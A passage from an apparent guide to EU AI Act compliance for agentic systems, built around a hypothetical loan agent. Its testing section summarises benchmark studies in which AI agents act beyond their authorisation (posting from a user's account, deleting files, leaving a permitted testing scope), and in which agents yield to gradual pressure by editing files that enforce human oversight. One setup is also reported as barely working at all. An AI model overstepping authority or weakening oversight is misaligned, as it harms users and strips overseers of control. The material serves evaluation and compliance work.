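Article 9(8) requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The provider can test during development but must complete the tests before release. The Act gives no numbers for these thresholds, and European standards do not yet provide them. According to the European Parliament's research service, the only harmonised standard for high-risk systems to appear by October 2026 covers quality management. Nannini and colleagues list separate drafts on risk management, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and cybersecurity. Until these are finished, a provider has to choose its own thresholds and justify them.

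The loan agent's provider could choose these:

| Measurement | Threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals recommended for applicants who in fact repaid | At most 8% | A wrongful refusal harms the applicant, who may never learn the cause |
| Difference in that rate between applicants with one job and with two | At most 3 percentage points | The stated purpose covers both groups |
| Runs in which the agent reaches a tool outside its list | None in 3,000 | The software gateway should make this impossible |
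| Deliberately wrong recommendations that loan officers notice | At least 90% | Oversight does not work if officers approve everything |

Setting the pass threshold before testing matters because a provider that has already seen a score of 91% can easily persuade itself that 90% is enough. An inspector can check the order by comparing the date of the test plan with the date of the first results.

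The first threshold also raises a data problem, because past applications include repayment records only for people the bank accepted. Article 10 requires the provider to identify such gaps and work out how to address them. An independent review of refused applications, like the one in the monitoring plan, could help address this gap.

### What is different about an agent

A conventional credit-scoring program turns one set of figures into one score, so a test case needs only an input and the right answer. An agent may query the register first for one applicant and the bank statements first for another, and both routes can be correct. A test case for an agent therefore needs to specify the starting state of every connected system, the request, the acceptable end states and the actions the agent must not take.

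The agent's actions also change those systems. An email to an applicant is hard to take back, whereas a wrong sentence in a chat does no harm until someone believes it. Most tests therefore have to run on copies of the bank's systems, and testers should inspect the copies afterwards instead of relying on the agent's own report. A copy lacks some features of the real setting, such as outages and colleagues who edit the same record. Article 9(7) allows testing in real-world conditions, which can reveal the problems these features cause.

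Errors also accumulate over a long task. Suppose an agent needs 50 steps and succeeds at each one 99% of the time. The chance that all 50 succeed is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

The agent completes about 60% of its tasks without an error. To raise that to 99%, it would have to fail at no more than about one step in 5,000.

The calculation assumes that every step must succeed, that all steps are equally reliable, and that errors are independent. Agents break all three assumptions. An agent may notice a failed search and repeat it, which raises its success rate. Later steps may have a lower success rate because the agent has more material to keep track of. Errors also tend to cluster, since an agent that misreads a salary in step 3 will use the wrong figure in every step that depends on it. Clustering leaves more runs free of errors than the formula predicts but makes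 the bad runs worse. A provider should therefore measure complete runs and use the formula only as a reminder that high success rates on single steps can still produce unreliable runs.

### What 300 clean runs prove

Now suppose the provider tests the loan agent 300 times and sees no serious failure. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs in a row would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

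A failure rate of 1% would produce this perfect record about one time in 20, so the provider can rule out rates above roughly 1% with 95% confidence. A bank that handles 20,000 applications a year could still see up to about 200 failures a year. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the failure rate is three divided by the number of clean runs, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 clean runs.

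This calculation also depends on assumptions that are easy to break with an agent:

- **The runs are independent.** If the 300 runs are 30 applications repeated ten times each, and the agent treats each application the same way every time, the provider has only 30 independent results. The upper limit is then about 10%.
- **The cases resemble real use.** A provider that fixes every failure and reruns the same 300 cases shows mainly that its fixes work on those cases. Attackers are a separate problem, because they search for the rare input that makes the agent fail.
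- **The testers notice every failure.** Caldwell and Harley (2026), in *ScopeBench*, gave eight models security-testing tasks that they could complete only by leaving the permitted scope. The models stayed within it in 34.4% to 86.7% of cases, and an AI reviewer found 331 violations that automatic checks had missed.
- **The agent stays the same.** A new model version or tool starts the count again.

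### Gradual pressure in an office

*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which a simulated office worker makes a series of requests to an agent. Most tests of language models judge one answer to one question. In this benchmark, the agent can list, read and write files in an isolated workspace, and its changes persist from one request to the next. The first requests are usually harmless. Later the worker may mention a deadline or a manager's wishes, and then asks for a change that would make a file unsafe, such as removing a required approval or falsely recording that someone completed their training. The agent fails only if the file ends up in the unsafe state, whatever the agent writes in the chat.

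The benchmark has 157 of these sequences, including 22 with only harmless requests. Twenty sequences are set in areas that the AI Act treats as high-risk, such as employment. Across nine models, the agents made the unsafe change in 44.4% of 1,403 scored cases.

| Model | Unsafe changes | Safe Agency Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| Seed 2.0 Lite | 87.2% | 6.3% |
| Devstral 2512 | 50.6% | 10.7% |
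| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.7% | 39.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 37.8% | 26.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.0% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 23.1% | 68.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 20.6% | 62.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.5% | 45.2% |

An agent that does nothing never makes an unsafe change, so the Safe Agency Score rewards agents for doing harmless work correctly while avoiding unsafe changes. When the researchers ran GPT-5.3 Codex in OpenAI's Codex software instead of their own, its rate of unsafe changes fell from 23.1% to 3.8%, but its Safe Agency Score fell to 0.6% because it rarely changed any file. A provider's test report should show both how often the agent does its job and how often it causes harm.

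The agents did worst in scenarios about weakening human control, where the average rate of unsafe changes was 93.3% and no model's rate was below 70%. Bisconti and colleagues conclude that human oversight cannot consist of a file the agent can edit. This is a sound reading of Article 14. If a settings file contains the rule that an officer must approve every loan, the loan agent should not have write access to that file.

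The exact percentages deserve less weight. The researchers ran each sequence only once per model, so they could not measure how much an agent's behaviour varies between attempts. The 93.3% appears to rest on about ten cases per model, since each model's score is a multiple of ten. The researchers also accept that these requests resemble ordinary editing, which may partly explain the high rate. In a real office, a manager may be entitled to change an approval rule. On the other hand, the reported rates may be too low, because about a fifth of all scored cases were ambiguous and the researchers counted them as safe. The paper's legal discussion uses slightly different totals, 42.6% overall and 94.0% for human control.

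The benchmark used general models with three simple tools, so a provider cannot cite it as evidence about its own agent, but the provider can use the same method. The loan agent's provider could have a simulated officer ask for a summary, then a shorter one, and finally one that leaves out a debt. Bisconti and colleagues argue that providers should treat this kind of gradual escalation as reasonably foreseeable misuse under Article 9. That seems right for high-risk agents, since people at work do push for exceptions, and a provider can hardly call the problem unforeseeable after researchers have published a test for it.

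### What the benchmark means for general-purpose assistants

Bisconti and colleagues also reach a much broader legal conclusion, that all general-purpose models could be high-risk, including the nine they tested. They interpret the European Commission's draft guidelines to mean that when several AI systems work together through linked actions, the whole system is high-risk.

The draft does not go that far, because paragraph 75 applies to linked actions only if together they serve an intended high-risk purpose. The paper leaves out this condition. Two agents that jointly plan a conference do not become high-risk by exchanging messages. In addition, Article 6 classifies systems, not models, a distinction that Bisconti and colleagues draw just before reaching their conclusion.

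Their example of an employee who filters job applications with a general assistant is more convincing. They argue that an assistant marketed as general-purpose covers every use its provider has not consistently forbidden, so the provider has the high-risk duties. This largely matches paragraph 12 of the draft. They support the argument with the European Commission's statement that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, but that statement concerns people who supervise or review a system and does not prevent a customer from choosing a new use. If the assistant's provider had clearly excluded recruitment, the employer could take on the provider's duties.

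Under the draft, whether an assistant is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, not its failure rate. The benchmark matters if the assistant is high-risk, because its provider then has to test for such failures.

### Agents that do more than they were asked

An agent can go beyond its task even when nobody pressures it to do anything unsafe. For *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 documented cases of this. In one, a user allowed an agent to consult a forum, and the agent also posted there from the user's account. They developed the cases into 286 tasks and ran each task in 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and agent software. In 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, the agent did something its user had not authorised. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the combinations.

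Agents overstepped almost as often overall at high reasoning effort (19.1%) as at low effort (19.3%). They overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%), so a provider that tests only for attacks will miss much of the problem. They overstepped less often in runs where they consulted the user before finishing (14.0% against 21.6%), but asking may not be the cause, because agents may ask more often in tasks where the limits are easier to see.

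Zhang and colleagues deliberately left the unauthorised actions technically possible and chose situations that give an agent a reason to take them, so their figures don't predict how often a deployed agent with restricted tools will take such actions. The results still show why a provider should not rely on the agent's judgement where software could enforce the limit.

The wording of a test can change its result. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder, and recorded whether they also deleted or changed things outside the job. When the request spelled out what the agent was allowed to do, Claude Code never overstepped. With that passage removed and nothing else changed, it overstepped in 17.1% of the paired scenarios. A provider that writes careful limits into every test request will therefore see less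 overstepping than customers who write "clean this up". If the product itself adds those limits to every request, it is realistic to include them in the tests.

The software around the model mattered even more. Qu and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the agent product it ran in. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had the lowest rates. A model supplier's safety results therefore cannot replace tests of the finished agent.

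Asking an agent how it would behave is no substitute for testing it either. *DelegationBench* (2026) reports that models ask for permission less often when they act than their own judgements suggest they should.

### What testing before release can show

A single failure in testing proves that an agent can fail. Tests can also support an upper limit on its failure rate, but only for the tested version and for cases like those tested.

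A provider can be more certain about limits that software enforces. If the loan agent has read-only access to the credit register and no other way in, it cannot alter an entry, whatever plan it makes. A tester can verify that permission directly instead of sampling hundreds of runs.

Tests cannot cover a tool that the agent does not have yet. If a provider adds a fifth tool to an agent that had four, about two-thirds of the possible five-step sequences of tool calls will include the new tool, so earlier tests cannot have covered them.

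The conditions the agent works in can change even if the provider changes nothing. An employer may redesign its payslips, or the credit register may start to record a new type of debt. Officers who checked every figure in the first month may stop after a year of good advice. Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout the agent's lifecycle, and testing before release cannot prove this.

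The provider can, however, state the conditions under which its results hold and make the software react when they no longer do:

> These results apply to the model version dated 12 March 2027, prompt version 3.2, the four tools in Annex D and the payslip formats in Annex G. The agent passes payslips in other formats to staff. If the model, the prompt or a tool changes, the agent makes no recommendations until we repeat the tests.

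Software cannot detect every change in this way. After release, the provider and the bank have to keep checking whether officers still read the documents, for example by repeating the test with deliberately wrong recommendations.

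## Conformity assessment, registration and supervision by authorities

After testing, the provider of a high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, which shows whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For most uses in Annex III, including recruitment and consumer credit, the provider assesses its own system, and no authority approves it before it goes on sale. The provider then signs a declaration, adds the CE marking and registers the system. Authorities can check all of this later.

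### Who carries out the assessment

Under the Act, an outside assessor is a notified body, meaning an organisation that a member state has designated to assess conformity. The table summarises Article 43 from Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act.

| System | Route |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as recruitment, exams and credit | The provider assesses the system itself, a procedure called internal control |
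| Biometric systems in Annex III | The provider may choose internal control or a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it must use a notified body |
| Products under Section A of Annex I, such as lifts, toys and medical devices | The manufacturer follows the procedure in the product's own law, which must also cover the AI requirements |

Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission may adopt if the standards are late or inadequate. Products under Section B of Annex I, such as cars and machinery, are outside Article 43 and are subject to their own laws.

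The loan agent evaluates creditworthiness, so its provider uses internal control. The provider may pay a consultant to help, but a certificate from the consultant has no status under Article 43. A bank that sees an "AI Act certificate" in a sales brochure should ask who issued it and what it covers.

An agent that searches a stadium's camera footage for banned fans identifies people remotely by their faces, so internal control is available only if harmonised standards or common specifications exist and the provider applies them in full. If neither exists when the high-risk duties start, every provider of such a system will need a notified body.

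The official text of the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, changes the product route in several ways:

- The assessment must now also cover the provider's quality management system.
- Notified bodies that already work under a product law, such as the one on medical devices, may assess the AI as well. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.
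- If a system is both a regulated product and listed in Annex III, the provider follows the product's procedure.

A high-risk component does not by itself force a manufacturer to use an outside body, but it does add a condition for self-assessment. Suppose the law on toys lets a manufacturer assess its own talking bear if it follows the toy standards. If the bear contains a high-risk agent, the manufacturer can avoid using an outside body only if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

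### What internal control checks

Annex VI describes internal control in three short steps. The provider must:

1. verify that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for matters such as design, testing, data and incidents, complies with Article 17
2. examine the technical file to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements
3. verify that the design process and the monitoring after release are consistent with the file

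The last step is probably the hardest for an agent, because its developers can change a prompt in a minute without telling whoever keeps the file. A reviewer of the loan agent could pick five prompt changes from the developers' records and look for the matching test reports. She could also compare the agent's live permissions with the tool list in the file.

A careful provider will add an independent reviewer, a written report and a comparison with its own website, none of which Annex VI requires. The comparison matters most for the intended purpose, since the technical file can be consistent with the design process while the sales team offers the agent for a use the file does not cover, such as mortgages.

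### What a notified body can demand

A notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical file. It can require more evidence or further tests, and it must run its own tests if it finds the provider's inadequate. It also audits the provider periodically. Certificates last at most four years for Annex III systems and five years for Annex I products before they need renewal.

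Two rules in Annex VII are hard to meet for a provider that builds its agent on another company's model. If all other reasonable means of checking have failed, the notified body can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters. A provider that rents the model over the internet does not have the parameters. If the training data falls short of the Act's requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again, which it cannot do with a model it doesn't control. A provider that needs a notified body should settle both points in its contract with the model supplier, or choose a model it can inspect and retrain.

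The provider also has to find a notified body with the right competence. Under the 2026 amendment, notified bodies apply for designation by code, and the list of codes brings the term "Agentic AI" into the Act under code AIH 0401, which is for emerging technologies that no other code covers. But code AIH 0301 already covers systems based on general-purpose models, which includes most agents. It is unclear whether a notified body needs one code or both to assess such an agent, so a provider would be safest with one that has both.

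### Declaration, CE marking and registration

The provider next draws up the EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes responsibility for the system's compliance. Under Annex V, the declaration must include the system's name and type, the provider's name and address, the standards applied, any notified body, and a signature with place and date. If the system processes personal data, the declaration must also state that the system complies with data-protection law. The provider of an agent that reads bank statements, for example, should check that this is true before signing.

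The EU declaration of conformity does not have to state the intended purpose. Unless the provider voluntarily adds a sentence on it, a declaration for "Loan Agent 3.2" doesn't show whether the provider assessed the agent for small consumer loans or for mortgages, and a buyer has to read the declaration together with the instructions.

The CE marking contains even less information. For software, the provider may use a digital marking if users can easily reach it through the interface or a machine-readable code. An agent that works only by email or inside other programs has no screen of its own, so its provider could put a link to the marking in the administrator's settings. If a notified body was involved, its number follows the marking and must also appear in any advertising that mentions the marking.

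The provider of an Annex III system must then register itself and the system in the EU database. Annex VIII requires the entry to describe the system's intended purpose and the "components and functions supported". The entry must also include the system's basic operating logic, the member states where it is available, a copy of the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use.

| Document | Includes the intended purpose? | Who can read it |
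|---|---|---|
| Technical file | Yes | Authorities and any notified body |
| Instructions for use | Yes | Deployers and, for most Annex III systems, the public |
| Declaration of conformity | No | Authorities and, for most Annex III systems, the public |
| CE marking | No | Anyone who uses the system |
| Database entry | Yes | The public, with exceptions |

There are two exceptions. Providers register systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a restricted part of the database, and they register critical infrastructure systems nationally. Public authorities that deploy a high-risk system must generally register their use as well.

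For other Annex III systems, anyone can compare the registered purpose with the provider's website. If the entry for the loan agent covers loans of up to €20,000 and a product page features a mortgage broker, either the entry or the page is wrong. The provider has to keep the entry up to date, so it should check the entry whenever it revises its sales material.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

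A provider that follows a harmonised standard benefits from a presumption of conformity once the EU's Official Journal has published the standard's reference. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, this shifts the burden of proof to authorities, who have to disprove conformity. The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard covers. An annex to each standard will show which of its clauses correspond to which requirements.

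The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for standards in ten areas:

- risk management
- data quality and governance
- logging
- transparency
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management
- conformity assessment

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to appear. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July and describes it as applicable to any sector. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July and its start as a harmonised standard to 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision. As of early December 2026, it appears to be the only standard whose reference the Journal has published for high-risk systems.

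EN 18286 helps a provider show that it has sound procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its agent, but not that the agent is accurate or that people can stop it safely. Its legal effect is also slightly uncertain, because Article 40(1) grants the presumption of conformity for the requirements in Section 2 of the high-risk chapter, whereas the duty to have a quality management system is in Section 3. The Commission's request covered that duty, and the amended Article 40(2) refers to a presumption for both sections, so authorities will probably accept that the presumption applies to the duty.

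Some presumptions do not depend on the missing standards. Under Article 42, a system trained and tested on data from the setting where its provider intends it to be used is presumed to meet the rule that data must reflect that setting. A clear statement of purpose helps because it identifies the setting. But an agent's provider may find it easier to prove that it tested the agent on Estonian payslips than that its supplier trained the model on them. Under Article 42, a high-risk system is also presumed to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products.

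None of the ten areas is specific to agents. The drafts on human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity are the most relevant, but an agent's provider would want answers to narrower questions, such as how to test a task with 50 steps, how often to recheck a tool that someone else controls, and what information an agent may retain. A standard written mainly for systems that turn one input into one output could leave the provider to answer all of these questions.

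Outsiders cannot easily find out whether the drafts will do better. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman. The group described AI standard-setting as "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies". It wanted the Commission to disclose the affiliations of the experts who develop the standards, and called for public access to the minutes and working documents of the drafting committee and its working groups.

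The European Commission replied that seven of its officials observe the committee and that it reviews every standard before the Official Journal publishes the reference. About a dozen officials had already reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. The standards organisations must also report every six months on how they involve smaller companies and civil society. But the Commission had earlier told the group that it held no documents on the experts' affiliations, so it is poorly placed to refute the charge of imbalance. Consumers have some voice. The consumer organisation ANEC says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

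The complaint matters for self-assessment because large model developers could help write the standards they later apply to their own agents. The Commission's review is a safeguard, but the Commission accepts that it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. After publication, a member state or the European Parliament can still object to a standard, and the Commission can then withdraw the reference to it.

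### How authorities check a provider's account

National market surveillance authorities can demand the technical file and compare it with the product. Anyone may send them a complaint, including a rejected loan applicant or a competitor. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can also obtain the documentation, although since the 2026 amendment they request it through the market surveillance authority. An equality body might suspect that the loan agent wrongly rejects more women because more women than men have two part-time jobs. If the file did not settle the question, the body could ask the market surveillance authority to organise tests of the agent.

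The procedure depends on what the authority suspects:

| Suspicion | Procedure | What the authority can require |
|---|---|---|
| The agent endangers health, safety or fundamental rights | Article 79 | Correction, withdrawal or recall, within 15 working days at most |
| The provider wrongly relied on an exception in Article 6(3) | Article 80 | Compliance with the high-risk rules, by a date that the authority sets |
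| The agent complies with the Act but is still dangerous | Article 82 | Measures that remove the danger |
| The CE marking, declaration, registration or technical file is missing | Article 83 | The missing item; if the problem persists, restriction or withdrawal |

Fifteen working days is enough time to correct a misleading web page or switch off a tool, but not to write a technical file from scratch, because the tests alone could take months.

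Article 80 matters most for the intended purpose. Suppose a provider registers a recruitment agent as exempt from high-risk classification because it only sorts applications by job title, but customers' screenshots show it ranking candidates. The authority evaluates the classification against Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. If it finds the agent high-risk, the provider must bring it into compliance. The provider faces a fine if it fails to do so in time or if it misclassified the agent to avoid the rules. A provider that promptly corrects an honest mistake does not face a fine under Article 80 itself.

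The first paragraph of Article 80 covers systems that the provider classified as not high-risk under Article 6(3), meaning systems that have a purpose listed in Annex III but fall under an exception. It does not clearly cover providers that claim their agent is outside Annex III altogether, although the article's heading is broad enough to include them. Sellers of any-task agents would usually make that claim. An authority could still use Article 79 if it had sufficient reason to think the agent presented a risk, but it would have no database entry to start from.

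### Fines

Article 99 sets maximum fines, as a fixed amount or a share of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year.

| Infringement | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% |
| Breach of a provider's duties | €15 million or 3% |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to authorities or notified bodies | €7.5 million or 1% |

The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower one to SMEs. The 2026 amendment extends the lower figure to small mid-caps, except for prohibited practices. For breaching a provider's duties, a company with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million, and an SME with a turnover of €20 million up to €600,000.

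An authority that sets a fine must consider, among other things, the system's purpose, the number of people affected, any money the company gained, and whether the company acted intentionally or negligently. A dated record of why the provider chose its statement of purpose could help show that a mistake was honest.

### When the AI Office is in charge

The Commission's AI Office, rather than national authorities, supervises some agents. Under the amended Article 75, it has exclusive competence over systems based on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the model. It also supervises AI systems that are, or are built into, very large online platforms and search engines.

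The AI Office supervises many of the best-known agents, because model developers increasingly sell agents built on their own models. If OpenAI sells such an agent, the AI Office supervises it as the provider, whereas a start-up that builds an agent on the same OpenAI model is supervised by a national authority. A national authority also supervises a bank that uses OpenAI's agent, for the bank's duties as a deployer, because the bank is not part of OpenAI's group.

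The competence based on a shared developer does not extend to:

- AI related to products under Annex I
- critical infrastructure
- certain systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities or financial institutions
- the administration of justice

The AI Office would normally supervise a model developer that sold a lending agent to banks, because the developer is not itself a financial institution. If the developer sold a medical device that used an agent to diagnose patients, national authorities would be responsible.

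The rule in Article 75 is harder to apply to an agent that lets customers choose between models from different suppliers, as several in the 2025 AI Agent Index do. If an agent runs on its developer's own model by default but also offers a competitor's, the article does not make clear whether the supervisor changes when a customer chooses the competitor's model. The AI Office would be the more sensible supervisor for both options, because the agent and its stated purpose stay the same.

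The AI Office can inspect premises, order a company to explain its system and appoint outside experts. It can fine a company under the 3% tier for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, including those that Article 99(4) does not list. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company complies. It can accept commitments from a company, such as a promise to remove recruitment templates from an office agent, and make them binding. If a national authority asks it to act, it must reply within four months.

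The AI Office is also responsible for any outside assessment that a system within its competence needs. It entrusts the work to a notified body, and the provider pays. This will mainly concern biometric systems, since Annex I products are mostly excluded.

### Whether self-assessment is enough

Under self-assessment, a provider writes a statement of purpose that may cost it money, then judges its own agent against that statement. Critics doubt that companies will do this honestly, because a broader purpose means more tests, a high-risk purpose means a technical file, and the people who decide on the wording usually want to start selling the product soon.

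Defenders reply that supervision and fines make dishonesty expensive, but how expensive depends on the company's size. Suppose a provider saves €400,000 by describing a high-risk agent as harmless, and would pay the maximum fine if caught. An SME whose maximum fine is €600,000 loses money on average only if the chance of discovery is above two in three (400,000 ÷ 600,000). For a company whose maximum is €60 million, a chance of about 0.7% is enough. Actual fines will often be below the maximum, which weakens the deterrent. For a small provider, the threat of losing its only product therefore probably matters more than the fine.

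Both threats depend on authorities checking compliance. According to recital 40 of the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk duties partly because national authorities were established late. They also shortened the public registration of exempt systems. They call this more proportionate and note that authorities can still request the provider's full assessment, but an authority must first have a reason to ask.

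Requiring a notified body for every high-risk agent would solve only part of the problem. An outside assessor would help most with testing, because it could reject a threshold the provider had set too low or try cases the provider had avoided. It would help less with a misleading intended purpose, because a provider that calls its agent an ordinary office assistant never applies for an assessment. Notified bodies might also struggle with the number of agents and how quickly they change.

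Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend outside assessment to the other Annex III uses without a new law. The Commission must consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. There can be little evidence on the first point before the duties start in December 2027. Until then, it is probably better to invest in authorities that compare registered purposes with sales pages and search for unregistered agents. Competitors may help, because a company that has paid to document its own lending agent has good reason to report a competitor that hasn't.

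## Deciding whether a change after release needs a new assessment

A conformity assessment covers a system as it was when the provider assessed it, but agents rarely stay the same for long. In its first year on sale, the loan agent could get a new prompt, a newer model and an extra tool. If any of these changes is a substantial modification, Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, and the result counts as a new AI system under recital 128. If not, the provider updates the technical file without a new assessment.

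The Commission has not yet explained how to tell a substantial modification from other changes. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a repost of a Commission text, lists guidelines on this among those the Commission plans, but no draft appears to have come out by early December 2026. Providers have to rely on the Act itself and on older product law.

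### The definition in Article 3(23)

A substantial modification must meet four conditions:

- There is a change to an AI system.
- It happens after the provider has placed the system on the market or put it into service.
- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it modifies the intended purpose that the provider assessed.

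The part about purpose clearly applies when a system moves from one use listed in Annex III to another. CERRE assumes that such a move is substantial, but finds the answer ambiguous when the purpose expands within one listed use. For example, if the provider starts to offer the loan agent for mortgages, the agent's use is still evaluating creditworthiness. But the wording suggests that a new assessment is needed, because it refers to the purpose the provider assessed, not the category in Annex III. It also has no exception for small changes, so raising the loan limit from €20,000 to €21,000 would count if the wording is read literally. CERRE wants the Commission to set a threshold for how significant a change must be.

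The part about compliance is vaguer, because "affected" could cover any effect, including an improvement. Recital 128 is broader still, since it refers to changes that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. On the broadest reading, almost every update to an agent would need a new assessment, and CERRE warns that this would discourage providers from improving their systems. Older product law gives some support to a narrower reading, on which only changes that create or increase a risk would need one.

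### The older test in the Blue Guide

Recital 128 says that the Act follows the "commonly established notion" of substantial modification in EU product law. The main explanation of that notion is the Blue Guide, the Commission's non-binding guide to EU product rules. As Nannini and colleagues summarise it, a software change creates a new product if three conditions are all met:

1. The change modifies the product's original functions, type or performance, and the initial risk assessment did not anticipate this.
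2. The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
3. Someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

The second condition supports the narrower reading of "affected". If an update only reduces the loan agent's wrongful refusals from 6% to 5%, no risk has increased.

The third condition is hard to apply to agents because, as Nannini and colleagues point out, an agent can change while a customer is using it, without anyone supplying it again. Article 43(4) largely removes this problem, since it requires a new assessment even if the current deployer just keeps using the modified system.

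According to CERRE, the Blue Guide does not require a provider to repeat tests or rewrite documents for aspects that a modification does not affect. For an agent, the difficulty is showing that an aspect is unaffected. A new prompt that seems to change only the wording of recommendations could also change how often the agent consults the credit register.

### Changes the provider planned

Under Article 3(23), a change that the provider planned in the initial assessment is not a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn after release, Article 43(4) adds that changes to the system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical file. The loan agent's quarterly adjustment of its risk threshold meets these conditions as long as it stays within the two points the file allows.

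It is less certain which agents "continue to learn". Most agents run on a model whose parameters stay fixed, but recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". An agent that stores information from past cases and handles new ones differently as a result probably fits that description.

Replacing the model does not fall under Article 43(4)'s rule for learning systems, because a person makes the change and the system does not learn it. The provider must instead rely on the general words "foreseen or planned" in Article 3(23). It would be sensible to document a planned replacement as thoroughly as Article 43(4) requires for learning systems.

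### A decision procedure

For a high-risk agent, these rules lead to five steps:

1. Compare the changed agent with the version that went through the conformity assessment, not with last month's version.
2. Check whether the purpose has changed, including in the sales material. If the new purpose goes beyond the assessed one, a new assessment is necessary.
3. Check whether the initial assessment planned for the change. If it did, and the agent stays within the planned limits and passes the planned tests, record the change and stop.
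4. If the change was unplanned, rerun the relevant tests against the original thresholds and look for risks that the risk assessment does not cover. If the agent misses a threshold or a new risk appears, either drop the change or carry out a new assessment.
5. If neither happens, record the reasons, update the technical file and add the change to a running list.

For step 4, CERRE suggests that a change is likely to affect compliance if it adds functions that create or increase risks, makes the system perform its task significantly better or worse, or significantly affects other qualities such as bias, robustness or how easily people can interpret the output. The performance criterion is wider than the Blue Guide's test because it also covers improvements.

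CERRE also sorts changes into four layers, which makes a useful checklist for step 1.

| Layer | What can change | Loan agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Further training, architecture, new types of data | The supplier releases a new version |
| System | Tools, data sources, prompts | The agent starts to read tax returns |
| Safeguards | Filters, guardrails, safety thresholds | The gateway checks the tool list weekly instead of nightly |
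| Organisation | Human oversight, responsibility for monitoring | Officers may approve recommendations in batches |

Changes in the last layer are the easiest to miss because they may not involve any code.

The provider also has to decide where to run the tests. Software companies often give a new version to a small share of users and compare the results. If the loan agent's provider did this, a version nobody had assessed would make recommendations about real applicants. CERRE notes that authorities could regard such a trial as research or as the deployment of a modified system. Article 60 allows tests in real-world conditions but requires a test plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. A simpler option is to run the new version on copies of applications without showing its recommendations to the officers.

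### Six changes to the loan agent

The same type of change can fall on either side of the line.

| Change | Probably no new assessment | Probably a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | A date converter that the file lists as optional and the provider has already tested | A tool that emails refusals to applicants |
| New underlying model | A newer version that passes every test in an assessed replacement plan | An unplanned version that wrongly recommends refusal for 10% of reliable applicants instead of 6% |
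| Revised system prompt | A corrected spelling mistake, with the same test results | An instruction to treat gaps in employment as a warning sign |
| Accumulated memory | Corrections to payslip formats, within limits set in the file | Notes on officers' past decisions, which the agent starts to imitate |
| Wider permissions | Read access to a second document store, as planned | Permission to change entries in the credit register |
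| Tool changed by its supplier | The credit register answers faster | The register adds a new risk score, and the agent starts to rely on it |

**New tools.** An agent that chooses among the tools in its file is not changing in the legal sense. Nannini and colleagues call this anticipated adaptive behaviour, provided that the initial assessment covered it. Adding an unlisted tool is clearly a change to the system, but it is debatable whether a harmless-looking tool affects compliance. A date converter cannot contact anyone, but if it confuses the day and the month, the agent may conclude that a payslip is out of date. The provider can find this out only by testing complete runs.

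A provider that adopts a new model version from its supplier must still consider whether the change needs a new assessment, because the loan agent may behave differently. CERRE leaves open whether such a swap is a substantial modification and says that it depends on what the initial assessment anticipated. The provider cannot know the weaknesses of a model that does not exist yet, but it can decide in advance which tests the model must pass. An authority might accept such tests as sufficient for the next version from the same supplier. It is less likely to accept them for a switch to a different supplier's model, which looks more like the change of software architecture in recital 128.

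The Act does not exempt changes that consist only of text, such as prompt edits, and CERRE's list of system changes includes revised prompts that unlock new capabilities. It is unclear whether minor edits need a new assessment. The provider should rely on test results to decide, because the size of an edit is poor evidence of its effect.

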